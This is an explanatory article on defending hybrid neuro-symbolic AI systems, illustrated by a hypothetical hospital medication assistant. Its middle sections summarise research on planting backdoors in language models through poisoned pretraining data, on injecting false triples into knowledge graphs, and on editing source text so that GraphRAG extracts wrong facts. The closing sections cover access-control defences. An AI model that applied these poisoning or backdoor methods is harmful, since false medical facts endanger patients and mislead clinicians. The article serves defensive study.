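# Securing Knowledge Bases and Training Data Together in Hybrid AI Systems

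## How hybrid systems use a knowledge base and a training set

A hybrid AI system combines a neural module with a symbolic module. The neural module is a network that learned its behaviour from examples, such as an image classifier or a language model. It can handle photographs and loosely worded text, for which nobody could write down all the rules in advance. The symbolic module draws conclusions from explicit facts and rules that people can read and edit. It applies a rule the same way every time, and a person can trace how it reached a result.

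Researchers also call such systems neuro-symbolic, though they disagree about how closely the modules must be integrated. Hakim, Adil and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Cybersecurity*, note that strict definitions include only systems whose two modules are trained together end to end, while broad ones also include a language model that calls a formal reasoning tool. The broad definition is more useful for security because an attacker has two stores of data to target whenever both modules affect the answer.

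### The two stores and what can go wrong in them

In a hypothetical hospital medication assistant, a neural module reads clinical notes and proposes prescriptions. A symbolic module then checks each proposal and warns the doctor of any problem it finds.

The symbolic module works from a knowledge base, the store of facts, rules and definitions that the system consults. Most of the assistant's facts are in a knowledge graph, a type of knowledge base that stores facts as links between entities. Each link is a triple consisting of two entities and the relation between them, such as (warfarin, interacts with, aspirin). Warfarin slows blood clotting, and adding aspirin raises the risk of bleeding. The assistant also has a set of prescribing rules. One rule tells the software to show a warning if the patient already takes a drug that interacts with the proposed one, so the software needs both this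 rule and the triple to warn about combining warfarin and aspirin.

The training set contains the examples the neural module learned from, including any used for fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task). The assistant learned from old notes paired with the medicines each patient was taking and the prescriptions clinicians wrote. The network doesn't look these examples up after training, but they still influence it through its weights, the numerical settings that training adjusts.

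Poisoning means deliberately adding, changing or removing stored data to make the system go wrong. An attacker could poison the graph by deleting the warfarin triple, or poison the training set by slipping in old notes with the wrong medicines attached. In its glossary of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, limits the word to interference during training. It uses "resource control" for an attacker's ability to alter a store that the model reads when it is asked a question. The wider sense of poisoning is more useful for hybrid systems, because one false fact can cause a wrong answer now and also corrupt later training.

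A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. For example, the assistant's network might recognise warfarin in ordinary notes but miss it whenever a certain stock phrase appears. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) defines the attacker's aim as two conditions on a trained model f. For an ordinary input x with correct answer y, f(x) = y. For the same input with the trigger added, written τ(x), f(τ(x)) = t, where t is the answer the attacker chose. The first condition makes backdoors hard to notice, because a hospital that tests the assistant on everyday notes will see the right answers.

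### Four ways of joining the modules

*A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) compares two schemes for classifying hybrid systems, one with six types and one with three. Both schemes are based on how work flows between the modules. For someone defending the data, it matters more which data store the system reads and when.

**A network recognises concepts and a logic program reasons over them.** DeepProbLog, the framework that Corallo and colleagues tested, works this way. The network outputs a probability for each possible reading of the input, and these probabilities add up to 1. The logic program then finds the probability of a conclusion by adding the probabilities of the readings that lead to it.

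In a hypothetical example, the network reads a badly typed note as warfarin with probability 0.9 and as a vitamin tablet with probability 0.1, and the doctor wants to add aspirin. Only the warfarin reading leads to a warning, so the warning has a probability of 0.9. Deleting the triple that links warfarin to aspirin lowers that probability to 0, although the network reads the note as well as before. With the triple intact, a poisoned training set that makes the network give warfarin only 0.05 lowers the probability of a warning to 0.05, although every fact and rule is correct.

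When answering a query, this design reads the knowledge base directly, but the training set affects the answer only through the weights. During training, the design reads both. DeepProbLog can learn from examples that label only the final answer, not the intermediate concepts. The correction passes back through the logic to the network, so a false fact in the knowledge base during training can teach the network to misread its input. If the graph named the vitamin instead of warfarin as the product that interacts with aspirin, the network would best match the recorded warnings by reading warfarin as the vitamin.

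In a related framework, networks supply all the facts about individual cases. Cima, Console and Papi (2026), in *Foundations of Formal Reasoning over Knowledge Bases Combining Symbolic and Sub-Symbolic Knowledge*, pair general axioms with trained classifiers. In their medical example, one classifier identifies pregnant patients, another identifies male patients, and an axiom rules out any overlap. Papi points out in *Integrating and Reasoning with Data-Induced Information* that both classifiers can still return a positive result for the same patient data. The framework then discards that combination of data because it treats the axioms as free of error. If an axiom were false, the same procedure would discard correct readings.

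**Rules shape the network's training.** Training works by lowering a loss, a number that measures the network's errors. Designers can add a penalty for breaking rules:

total loss = error on the examples + λ × rule violations

Here λ sets how heavily the rules count. Training uses the training set and the rules together, but the finished network does not refer to either. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, stress that such penalties encourage compliance without enforcing it, since training can accept a broken rule in exchange for a better fit elsewhere. They add that incorrect constraints may degrade performance. A false rule affects the network's weights, so correcting the rule afterwards has no effect until someone retrains the network.

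Enforcing the rules requires a separate layer, called a shield, that checks outputs while the system is in use. Renkhoff and colleagues describe two positions for it. A shield placed before the network removes unsafe options from its choices, while one placed after checks the network's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. The medication assistant's symbolic module also sits after the network, but it warns the doctor instead of replacing the choice. Both kinds of check apply the rules at every decision, so a false rule takes effect immediately. Marra and colleagues note that the guarantees also depend on what the network perceived. If the network misses the warfarin in a note, the symbolic module compares aspirin with an incomplete list of medicines and gives no warning.

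In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages or triples from a store when a user asks a question, and a language model answers from them. For example, when a doctor asks whether a patient on warfarin may take aspirin, the software fetches the triples about both drugs and gives them to the model with the question. RAG is attractive because the owner can change the model's knowledge, in NIST's words, "without the need for retraining". An attacker can do the same. *RAG Safety* (2025) describes attacks in which false triples added to a graph mislead the model that answers from it. The training set affects answers indirectly, by shaping how the model uses what it receives and what it answers when the search finds nothing.

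**A neural extractor builds the knowledge graph from text.** *Semantic Reasoning in Medicine* (2026), a review of medical knowledge graphs, covers question-answering systems that extract triples about diseases, symptoms and laboratory tests. Such a system is exposed when developers train the extractor, when the extractor reads the source text, and at every later query, which relies on the finished graph. An error in the training set or source text can add a false triple to the graph. Repairing the extractor does not remove that triple, so someone has to delete it or rebuild the graph.

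### The assistant's inventory

A defender needs to know who writes to each store and how quickly a change takes effect. In hospitals the writers are often outsiders. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* describes an emergency department that bought its drug knowledge base from one vendor with monthly updates, and later from another with weekly updates. Rules can take effect very quickly. In the ordering system that *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals* describes, the software runs the rule engine whenever a physician submits an order. The assistant and the inventory below are invented, but the inventory follows arrangements like these.

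| Store | Who writes to it | What the system derives from it | When an edit takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug knowledge graph | Vendor, hospital pharmacists, neural extractor | Inferred interactions; questions for training | At the next query; in the network, after retraining |
| Prescribing rules | A few pharmacists | Warnings; penalties during training | At the next order; in the network, after retraining |
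| Code lists that match drug names, identifiers and classes | Vendor, hospital IT staff | The match between a note, a triple and a rule | At the next query |
| Texts for the extractor | Publishers, drug makers | New triples | After the next extraction run |
| Training set | Clinicians, through their notes; annotators; software that turns triples into questions | The weights of the network and the extractor | After retraining |

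The delay before retraining gives the hospital a chance to find a bad training example while it is still harmless. After retraining, deleting the example no longer helps, because its effect is in the weights. A changed fact in the knowledge base is easier to undo, but it can cause harm immediately.

A fault in a knowledge base can take effect quickly and still go unnoticed for years. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated an alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston that reminded doctors to test thyroid function in patients who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for at least a year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. The fault was hard to notice because the alert still worked for existing patients, who kept the old code, and new patients would not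 have triggered it for a year anyway. It was discovered in February 2013, when it spoiled a demonstration of the system. Wright and colleagues estimated that it had suppressed 9,774 alerts.

### Why guarding one store is not enough

The argument for protecting the two stores together has two premises. The first is that either store can determine an output by itself. In the warfarin example, a missing triple suppressed the warning even though the network was sound, and a poisoned network almost entirely suppressed it even though the triple was in place. The damage from a real attack depends on the system and the attacker's target. Corallo and colleagues found that clean rules completely blocked some attacks made through the training set but did not stop others.

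The second premise is that each store helps to build or check the other. Using knowledge graphs to produce training data is already common in medical AI. DSQA, a system covered in *Semantic Reasoning in Medicine*, uses one graph both to generate training questions and to answer users' queries. The *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) describes a separate model trained to turn triples into sentences, because a language model cannot learn from structured data directly. *MedReason* (2025) used a knowledge graph to produce step-by-step reasoning for about 45,000 medical questions with answers, then fine-tuned several language models on the results. Neural extractors work in the other direction, adding material from text to the graph. Rules in the knowledge base can also be used to check a network that learned from the training set.

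The first premise means that an attacker shut out of one store can turn to the other. The second means that controls on a store may not protect even that store. Suppose the hospital allows only two pharmacists and the extractor to write to the graph. An attacker who poisons the extractor's training set gets false triples into the graph through the extractor's authorized account. Or suppose the hospital screens all training examples from outside but trusts the questions that its own software generates from the graph. A false triple in the graph then enters the training set unscreened, as part of an internally generated question.

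The first premise holds for any system in which both modules affect the answer. The second has to be checked for each system. For example, a hospital that writes its rules by hand, never trains on its knowledge graph and never lets a neural network write to it has far fewer attack routes to close. It also doesn't follow that both stores need equal spending, since some routes are much harder to use than others.

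That last point supports a serious objection. A rule base is often small and written by experts, and few people can change it, so a hospital might do better to spend its effort on the training data, which many people handle. Corallo and colleagues assume this in their experiments, where the attacker can alter images and labels but not the logic program. Some real rule bases fit this description. Hospital pharmacists wrote the Chinese rule set from recorded medication errors, and it began in 2013 with 150 drugs. An attacker would probably need a pharmacist's account or help to change it.

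The objection holds when a few named people write the rules, someone reviews every change, and the rules depend only on facts under the same control. Brigham and Women's had only 201 active alerts, maintained by its own specialists, and still did not meet the last two conditions. One alert suggested drugs such as aspirin for heart patients who were not yet taking any drug of that class, and it used an outside service to check which drugs belonged to the class. After a server restart, the service began to report that none did, and the alert fired about 69,600 extra times in 19 days, although nobody had changed the rule. In another case, someone added two clauses to a rule on lead screening for two-year-olds, apparently by accident, and the alert failed for 850 days. Staff were supposed to log every change, but the log had no entry for this one.

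These were accidents, so they don't show how often attackers try to cause such failures. But they show that a harmful edit can survive for years in a small, expert-run rule base, and that an attacker could tamper with the rules through the lists they depend on. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) later collected nine failures from several healthcare organisations. Faulty lists of the routes by which patients take a drug were a common cause.

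The objection is weaker still for the graph, which is usually larger than the rule base and changes more often. When the emergency department switched vendors, the new knowledge base covered fewer drugs and had no warnings about duplicate prescriptions or conflicts between a drug and a disease. A pharmacist can read through the rules for 150 drugs, but few hospitals could read every line of a vendor's weekly update.

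## How much damage small changes to each store can do

How closely a hospital has to inspect its data depends on how small a harmful change can be. By changing less than 1% of the material, researchers have done measurable damage to training sets, finished knowledge graphs and graphs that software builds from text. The damage ranged from gibberish that any user would notice to fluent false answers that the attacker had chosen.

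### Training sets

A language model first learns from a very large body of general text, a stage called pretraining. Earlier studies of poisoning at this stage assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, large models are safer because an attacker could not plausibly plant 0.1% of their training text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption by fixing the number of poisoned documents while increasing the amount of clean text.

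They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (another word for weights), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They trained 72 models in total, including repeat runs and some runs with half or double the usual amount of text. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

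The planted behaviour was close to harmless. The model wrote gibberish when the trigger appeared and normal text otherwise. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it straight after pretraining, using perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is. They treated a rise of more than 50 as a sign of visibly broken text, and 250 documents produced rises of more than 200. A doctor who saw gibberish in place of a prescription would know something was wrong, but might never notice a missing interaction warning. The experiment also left out post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a usable assistant, so it could not show whether the backdoor would survive them.

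Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with two other behaviours. In one test, a model switched from English to German at the trigger. The attack's success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples, though further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. In the other, they fine-tuned a finished assistant to obey harmful requests only when the trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution by clean data. The attacker probably also benefits because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to make the model unlearn its response.

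General quality follows a different pattern. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model predicts clean text after training on a corrupted share ε of data. The relative loss grew roughly as

loss ≈ C × ε^a

where C and a depend on the model and on how long it has trained. Here more clean text does help, because it lowers ε. A hospital could therefore dilute careless errors by collecting more notes and still leave a deliberate backdoor at full strength.

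Dilution also makes a backdoor harder to find. Suppose 250 of 200,000 clinical notes are poisoned (the numbers are invented), and a reviewer who would recognise any poisoned note reads 1,000 notes at random. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − 250/200,000)^1,000, or about 71%. If the same 250 were among 2 million notes, the chance would fall to about 12%.

Later work supports the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but it gives no single threshold. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found in 161 fine-tuning runs that this number decided whether a hidden action took hold, and that nothing took hold below 750, even where those 750 made up 49% of the data. In a much smaller test, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a reliable backdoor from 15 poisoned examples in a 7-billion-parameter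 model and from 23 in a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The threshold evidently depends on the behaviour, the model and the training method.

A harmful backdoor that lasts through post-training seems to need far more poisoned data than one that makes a model output gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the text (about 500,000 documents) so that the models would run a command of the attacker's choosing. They then gave the models a full course of clean post-training, which turned them into agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The largest model still produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest, which had 600 million parameters. Poisoned and clean models scored about equally well on ordinary tasks.

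That success rate came from a trigger that occurs naturally in users' requests. With a rare string as the trigger, the rate for the largest model was 10.5%. Reducing the number of poisoned documents to 2,500 lowered the rate to 1.4%, in a single training run. All the models were trained on the same amount of text, so these experiments cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. They do show that the figure of 250 documents does not carry over to other behaviours, so it cannot be used to estimate how many false notes would make the medication assistant overlook warfarin.

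An attacker also has to get the documents into the training text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found this feasible through web pages where the public can post comments, even after developers filter the crawled pages. A hospital cannot control that route. If its assistant starts from a language model that another company pretrained, the hospital can inspect only the data it adds later.

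### Finished knowledge graphs

*RAG Safety* tested what an attacker could do to a finished graph by only adding triples. The attacker could read the graph and knew which question to target, but could not see the retrieval software, the language model's weights or the correct answer. Every added triple had to use entities and relations already in the graph, so that no unfamiliar name would reveal the attack. For each question, the researchers picked five plausible wrong answers and added up to four triples to support each, for a total of at most 20 new triples among the roughly 4,200 surrounding the question's subject in Freebase, a large public knowledge graph.

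The table shows F1 and exact match scores, in per cent, for four question-answering systems before and after the attack, on two sets of questions, WebQSP and the harder CWQ. F1 falls when a system gives wrong answers or leaves out right ones. Exact match is the share of questions for which the system returns all the right answers and no others.

| System | How it uses the graph | F1, WebQSP | F1, CWQ | Exact match, WebQSP |
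|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | A model fine-tuned on the graph plans the search and writes the answer | 70.3 → 38.1 | 54.9 → 36.5 | 45.8 → 8.9 |
| SubgraphRAG | Software scores triples one at a time; a general model answers from the best | 66.9 → 50.2 | 49.7 → 41.8 | 51.3 → 27.5 |
| G-retriever | Software turns the retrieved triples into numbers that it feeds to the model | 52.4 → 46.3 | Not run | 31.9 → 25.9 |
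| GCR | A fine-tuned model proposes answers; a general model chooses among them | 71.1 → 63.9 | 52.3 → 46.9 | 44.3 → 34.5 |

RoG lost 46% of its F1 on WebQSP, and GCR lost 10%. Adding 20 randomly altered triples lowered RoG's F1 only to 67.4, so the damage depended on which triples were added, not just how many.

The attack did less damage to RoG than the collapse in its exact matches suggests. RoG still gave at least one right answer to 76% of the WebQSP questions, compared with 86% before the attack. Much of the damage consisted of false answers mixed in with true ones. For example, one CWQ question was about the languages of the country that had appointed Michelle Bachelet to office. RoG answered Spanish before the attack, and Italian, German, French and Spanish after it.

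A mostly correct answer can be more dangerous than an absurd one. If a doctor asked the medication assistant which painkillers suit a patient on warfarin, one false triple could add aspirin to an otherwise sound list. The interaction rule would still produce a warning when the doctor ordered aspirin, unless someone had also tampered with the triple the rule needs.

RoG and SubgraphRAG, the two systems the researchers examined at this level, retrieved at least one false triple for over 90% of the attacked questions. The language models then filtered out some of the false information. On CWQ, SubgraphRAG repeated a false answer for only about half of the questions where it had retrieved one.

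The researchers also concluded that models with stronger graph reasoning are more sensitive to poisoning, but their evidence is thin. They tried six language models as the answering component of RoG, and the one fine-tuned on the graph lost the largest share of its F1, 46%. But the others lost between 36% and 44%, and the weakest of the six had the second-largest loss. When the researchers scored only the top-ranked answer, the fine-tuned model lost proportionally less than four of the other five. It still had the highest F1 of the six under attack. These results give a hospital no good reason to avoid fine-tuning a model on its own graph.

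The attack may have worked especially well against RoG because the researchers predicted the paths a search would follow through the graph with the same fine-tuned model that RoG uses to plan its searches. An attacker without that model might do less well.

### Graphs built from text

When software builds a graph from documents, an attacker can corrupt the graph without having access to it. In an early medical demonstration, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024, Yang and colleagues used machine-generated abstracts to alter a graph of drugs and diseases drawn from the research literature. More recent studies have attacked systems that use a language model for extraction. These systems split the documents into chunks, extract triples from each chunk and merge the results into one graph. When two chunks mention the same thing, the software has to recognise this, or the graph will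 hold two unconnected entities instead of one.

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) targeted that recognition step in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*. They changed 60 of the 134,072 words (0.045%) in a Wikipedia page about the Russo-Ukrainian War. The accuracy of Microsoft's GraphRAG, a widely studied system of this type, fell from 95% to 50%, and that of LightRAG, a lighter system, fell from 90% to 45%.

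The edits left each sentence readable but obscured which names and pronouns referred to the same thing. For example, a drug leaflet might introduce warfarin in one sentence and say in the next that it interacts with aspirin. If an edit obscures what "it" refers to, the extractor may attach the interaction to an unrelated entity, and the triple linking warfarin to aspirin never enters the graph, even though the leaflet would still look fine to a pharmacist.

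GraphRAG's version of the war page went from 347 entities and 379 links to 327 entities and 390 links, but only 28% of the original links survived, so checking the graph's size would not have revealed the damage. Some of that turnover may be ordinary, because a language model can extract different triples from the same text each time. But a cruder attack that replaced words with synonyms lowered accuracy only to 85%, which suggests that the choice of words caused most of the harm.

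The researchers had a language model write only 20 to 30 questions per document, which they checked by hand. A fall of 45 percentage points therefore represents roughly 9 to 14 questions per document, so its exact size is uncertain, but a drop that large is unlikely to be chance.

In a separate attack, Wen and colleagues rewrote selected passages so that the system would give a chosen wrong answer. Across three documents, the system gave that answer to an average of 91% of the targeted questions. Their headline result is 93.1% success with 48 altered words, but 48 was the smallest edit they made to that document, and the average was 155.

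Both of these attacks require someone to alter text that the system already trusts. In *KEPo*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who can only publish new text and wait for the system to collect it. The researchers first tested older methods designed for RAG systems that retrieve passages directly. One of these methods, PoisonedRAG, made such systems give the attacker's answer 79.8% of the time on average. Against GraphRAG, it succeeded 40.1% of the time when GraphRAG searched individual entities and links, and 10.7% when it searched summaries of whole regions of the graph. Extraction had broken up the planted passages, and the resulting triples had so few connections to genuine ones that the search ranked them low.

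KEPo, the researchers' own method, presents the false claim as the latest stage in an invented history that starts from a true fact. The false triples connect to genuine ones, and the language model tends to treat the most recent stage as the current truth. The strongest version succeeded 73.1% of the time in the entity-level search and 33.1% in the search of summaries. On a set of medical questions, its rates were 64.3% and 44.8%, compared with 15.2% and 10.4% for PoisonedRAG. The method is especially worrying in medicine, where drug advice does change and a false revision can look much like a true one.

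Converting text to a graph did not reliably stop older poisoning attacks. One of them, CorruptRAG, succeeded 54.1% of the time in GraphRAG's entity-level search. If a hospital relied on graph extraction to filter out planted text, its protection would depend heavily on its search settings.

An attacker who has reached the running system can also make its answers worse. *GraphRAG-LTM* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three levels of access, using one language model whose average answer score was 30.8 without an attack. An attacker who could see only the search rankings reworded users' questions so that relevant passages dropped out, which lowered the score to 19.8. Access to the retriever's internal calculations made the rewording more effective and lowered the score to 14.7. An attacker who could also delete connecting triples lowered it only slightly further, to 13.9.

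Deletion could do more harm than it did in this test. The attacker deleted triples from the temporary graph that the software assembles for one question, after the rewording had already cut the system's score by more than half. A rule engine also can't draw on other passages when a fact is missing, as a language model can, and the medication assistant's warning about warfarin and aspirin depends on a single triple.

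In the text attacks, corruption passed from documents into a graph. Where a hospital also uses its graph to write training questions, the corruption can spread into the training data and multiply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the software writes ten questions from each triple. Twenty-five false triples would then become 250 poisoned training examples. Whether those would plant a backdoor depends on the behaviour and the model, and neither Wen and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues traced their false triples into model training.

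### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

| Study | What the attacker could change | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 250 documents in the pretraining text | Rise in perplexity after the trigger | Gibberish at all four model sizes |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.1% of the pretraining text | Prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts | 92.7% for the largest model, with a naturally occurring trigger |
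| *RAG Safety* | Up to 20 added triples per question | Relative loss of F1 over all test questions | 10% to 46%, depending on the system and question set |
| Wen and colleagues, general attack | 60 of 134,072 words | Questions answered correctly | From 95% to 50% in GraphRAG |
| Wen and colleagues, targeted attack | 155 to 334 words per document on average | Targeted questions that got the attacker's answer | 91% on average |
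| Chen and colleagues | New text for the system to collect | Questions that got the attacker's answer | 33% to 73% on average in graph-based systems |
| Tang and colleagues | The user's question, and triples in a temporary graph | Average answer score | From 30.8 to 13.9 |

The table's figures, from 92.7% down to those for the weakest attacks on graphs, cannot be read as a ranking because the same attack can produce different percentages depending on how its effect is measured. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. After an attack, it gives the attacker's answer to 32 of those 80 and to 16 of the 20 it was already getting wrong. The attack has succeeded on 48% of all questions, or on 40% of those the system used to get right, and accuracy has fallen by 32 percentage points.

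The published studies differ in this way. Chen and colleagues report both of the first two measures, which are 63.2% and 50.5% for the basic version of KEPo on medical questions in GraphRAG's entity-level search. Corallo and colleagues, whose backdoors target systems with a logic layer, count only inputs that the model classified correctly before they added the trigger. The 46% loss for RoG is relative to its starting score and equals 32 points of F1, whereas Wen and colleagues' general attack lowers accuracy by 45 points.

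Counting an attack as successful if any of several attempts works inflates its success rate still more. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 32 works is 1 − 0.95^32, or about 81%. Hu and colleagues argue that this way of counting is justified because a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an agent that runs commands, but the rate per attempt would be more informative for a single prescription.

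Attackers in these studies also start with different advantages, and researchers do not agree on how to describe them. Wen and colleagues call their attacker "gray-box", meaning partly informed, because the attacker can edit the source text but never sees the graph. The KEPo team left the same attack out of its comparison, saying it requires full access to the database. In most of the graph experiments, the attacker also knew the exact questions in advance.

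That last advantage matters more as a store grows. Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Poisoning the Neighborhood*, tested PoisonedRAG on stores of ordinary documents. The software always retrieved a planted document for questions the attacker had prepared for. For new questions on the same topic, it did so 90.8% of the time in a store of 10,000 documents but 9.6% of the time in a store of 100,000, because more genuine documents competed with the planted ones. Clean material weakened this attack on retrieval, though it had little effect on the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted through training. A rate measured on a small test store may therefore greatly overstate the danger to a hospital's full document collection, unless the attacker can guess what its doctors will ask.

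## Deciding who may read and change facts, rules and training examples

Each of the attacks described so far depended on something the attacker could read or change, such as a graph that accepted new triples or a collection that took in public text. Access control means deciding which people and programs may do what to each item, and having software refuse everything else. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found 42 papers mainly about poisoning a store before retrieval, but only 4 mainly about keeping the store sound. They group access control with methods for protecting secrets, which is the aim of most work on it. Permission to write matters more against poisoning, but permission to read matters too.

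### Splitting up the right to write

A single write permission is too broad for the medication assistant. The hospital can split it into separate rights to propose a change, approve it and publish it to the live system. In the earlier example, a poisoned extractor used its authorised account to add false triples to the graph. If that account could only propose changes, a pharmacist would have to approve the triples before they could affect queries.

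Permission to publish changes should be separate from permission to edit, because some changes are safe only when released together. The amiodarone alert in Boston failed when a drug's code changed but the rule that used the code did not. Someone who releases changes in matched sets but cannot edit codes or rules is well placed to catch such a mismatch and has little power to cause other harm.

Rules need stricter permissions than single facts. Deleting one interaction triple from the drug graph removes the warnings about one pair of drugs, but adding a bad condition to the rule that reads those triples can remove every interaction warning. Changing a definition can also affect many conclusions. For example, every rule about anticoagulants needs the triple (warfarin, is a kind of, anticoagulant) to cover warfarin. The hospital should therefore set permissions according to how many conclusions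 depend on an item, whether it is a rule or a fact. Software can estimate this by removing the item from a copy of the knowledge base and rerunning past orders through the rules.

### Roles and attributes

In role-based access control, an administrator gives permissions to roles, such as pharmacist or annotator, and each person gets the permissions of the roles they hold. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the dominant method in business systems for decades. It is simple to run and supports least privilege, the principle that users get only the access their work requires. When a pharmacist leaves, the hospital removes their role and doesn't have to find every triple they could edit.

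Attribute-based access control tests a condition on the properties of the user and the item, and sometimes on circumstances such as the time of day. Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, uses a simple condition of this kind for a store that several organisations, called tenants, share. User u may read item v only if

tenant(v) = tenant(u) and sensitivity(v) ≤ clearance(u)

The hospital could write a similar condition for changes, allowing a user to approve a triple only if the user is a pharmacist and someone else proposed it. The pharmacist role alone cannot enforce the second requirement, because it depends on who proposed each triple. But each decision then relies on the attributes being correct, so anyone who can edit the field that records the proposer can get round the condition.

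### Biba's integrity levels

Neither method determines which permissions a hospital should grant. Kenneth Biba proposed a principle for choosing them in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. Every program and item gets an integrity level. An item's level reflects how much damage sabotaging it could do, and a program's level reflects how far its user is trusted and what its task requires.

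These levels are separate from levels of secrecy. Biba's example is a database of interstate roads. Many people need to read it, but very few should be able to change it, because military logistics would depend on it in an emergency. Facts about drug interactions are similar, since they are public knowledge but a false one can kill a patient.

Writing il(x) for the level of x, the strict version of the policy has two main rules for a program s and an item o:

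- s may write to o only if il(o) ≤ il(s).
- s may read o only if il(s) ≤ il(o).

The first rule stops an untrusted program from altering a trusted item. The second stops a trusted program from reading untrusted data and copying any corruption into trusted items. Together they ensure that information can never reach an item more trusted than its source, however many programs handle it. If s reads o₁ and writes to o₂, then il(o₂) ≤ il(s) ≤ il(o₁), and the same inequality holds at every further step.

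That guarantee suits hybrid systems, because corruption can spread from a text to a triple, then to a training question and finally to a network's weights. The drawback is that a network trained on thousands of clinicians' notes can rank no higher than the least trusted note, and neither can any triple it extracts.

The strict policy would stop the assistant from working if it were applied everywhere. The symbolic module could not read clinical notes, so it could not check a prescription against them, and the extractor could never add anything to the graph. The MITRE report describes two looser versions. Under the ring policy, a program may read anything but may write only at or below its own level, and it must itself check whatever it reads. Under the low-water-mark policy, a program may also read anything, but its level drops to that of the least trusted item it has read.

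The ring policy suits the assistant's rule engine, which reads notes and writes only warnings. The strict policy suits the programs that change the graph and the training set, provided the hospital has a controlled way to raise the level of a good item.

### Clark and Wilson's certified procedures

In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson described a model in which protected data can change only through certified procedures, each of which takes the data from one valid state to another. They took the model from accounting, where bookkeepers follow set procedures that keep the books balanced. Each permission links a user, a procedure and the data on which that user may run it. A pharmacist, for example, could run an "approve interaction" procedure on interaction triples but would have no general right to write to the graph.

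A certified procedure may accept untrusted input, but for every possible input it must either produce valid protected data or reject the input. Biba's strict policy has no such way for untrusted data to become trusted. The safety of this approach depends entirely on how well the procedure tests its input, which is a separate problem.

Clark and Wilson also divide duties between people. In a purchase, for example, one employee orders the goods, another records their arrival and a third authorises payment, so an employee who wants to steal needs an accomplice. For the same reason, the person who certifies a procedure may not run it.

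The table applies both models to the medication assistant. The arrangement is hypothetical. Trust levels run from 1 (lowest) to 3 (highest), and nobody may approve their own proposal.

| Item | Level | May propose | Must approve | May publish | May read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing rules, drug classes and code lists | 3 | Pharmacists; vendor and IT staff for codes | Two senior pharmacists | Release manager | Rule engine, pharmacists |
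| Facts in the drug graph | 2 | Vendor, pharmacists, extractor | One pharmacist | Release manager | Rule engine, neural module; staff, one query at a time |
| Reviewed training examples | 2 | Annotators; software that writes questions from the graph | A data reviewer | Training engineer | Training software, data reviewers |
| Clinical notes and outside texts | 1 | Clinicians, publishers | Nobody, while they stay at level 1 | Not applicable | Neural module, extractor; rule engine and the care team, for notes |
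| The assistant's saved memory | 1 | The assistant | Nobody, while it stays at level 1 | Not applicable | The assistant, for the same patient |

The vendor's weekly update is the weak point of this scheme, because one pharmacist cannot read all of it. If the hospital accepts the update automatically, the vendor in effect holds the rights to propose, approve and publish changes. As a compromise, the hospital could accept new interactions automatically but have a pharmacist review deletions and changes to drug classes, since doctors are less likely to notice a missing warning than an extra one.

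### Permissions on triples, embeddings and weights

A restriction on a document does not automatically carry over to data that software derives from it. In the systems Thornton studied, each passage inherits the labels of its source document, but the entities in the graph have no labels because documents with different restrictions may mention the same entity.

The right permission for a triple depends on how its sources support it. Suppose a private note records that a patient takes warfarin and a public leaflet warns against combining warfarin with aspirin. Software that infers "this patient should avoid aspirin" needs both sources. Only someone who may read both should see the result, which should get the lower of the two sources' integrity levels. If two documents each state the same triple in full, permission to read either is enough, and the triple can get the higher level. To apply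 these rules, the software must record every triple's sources.

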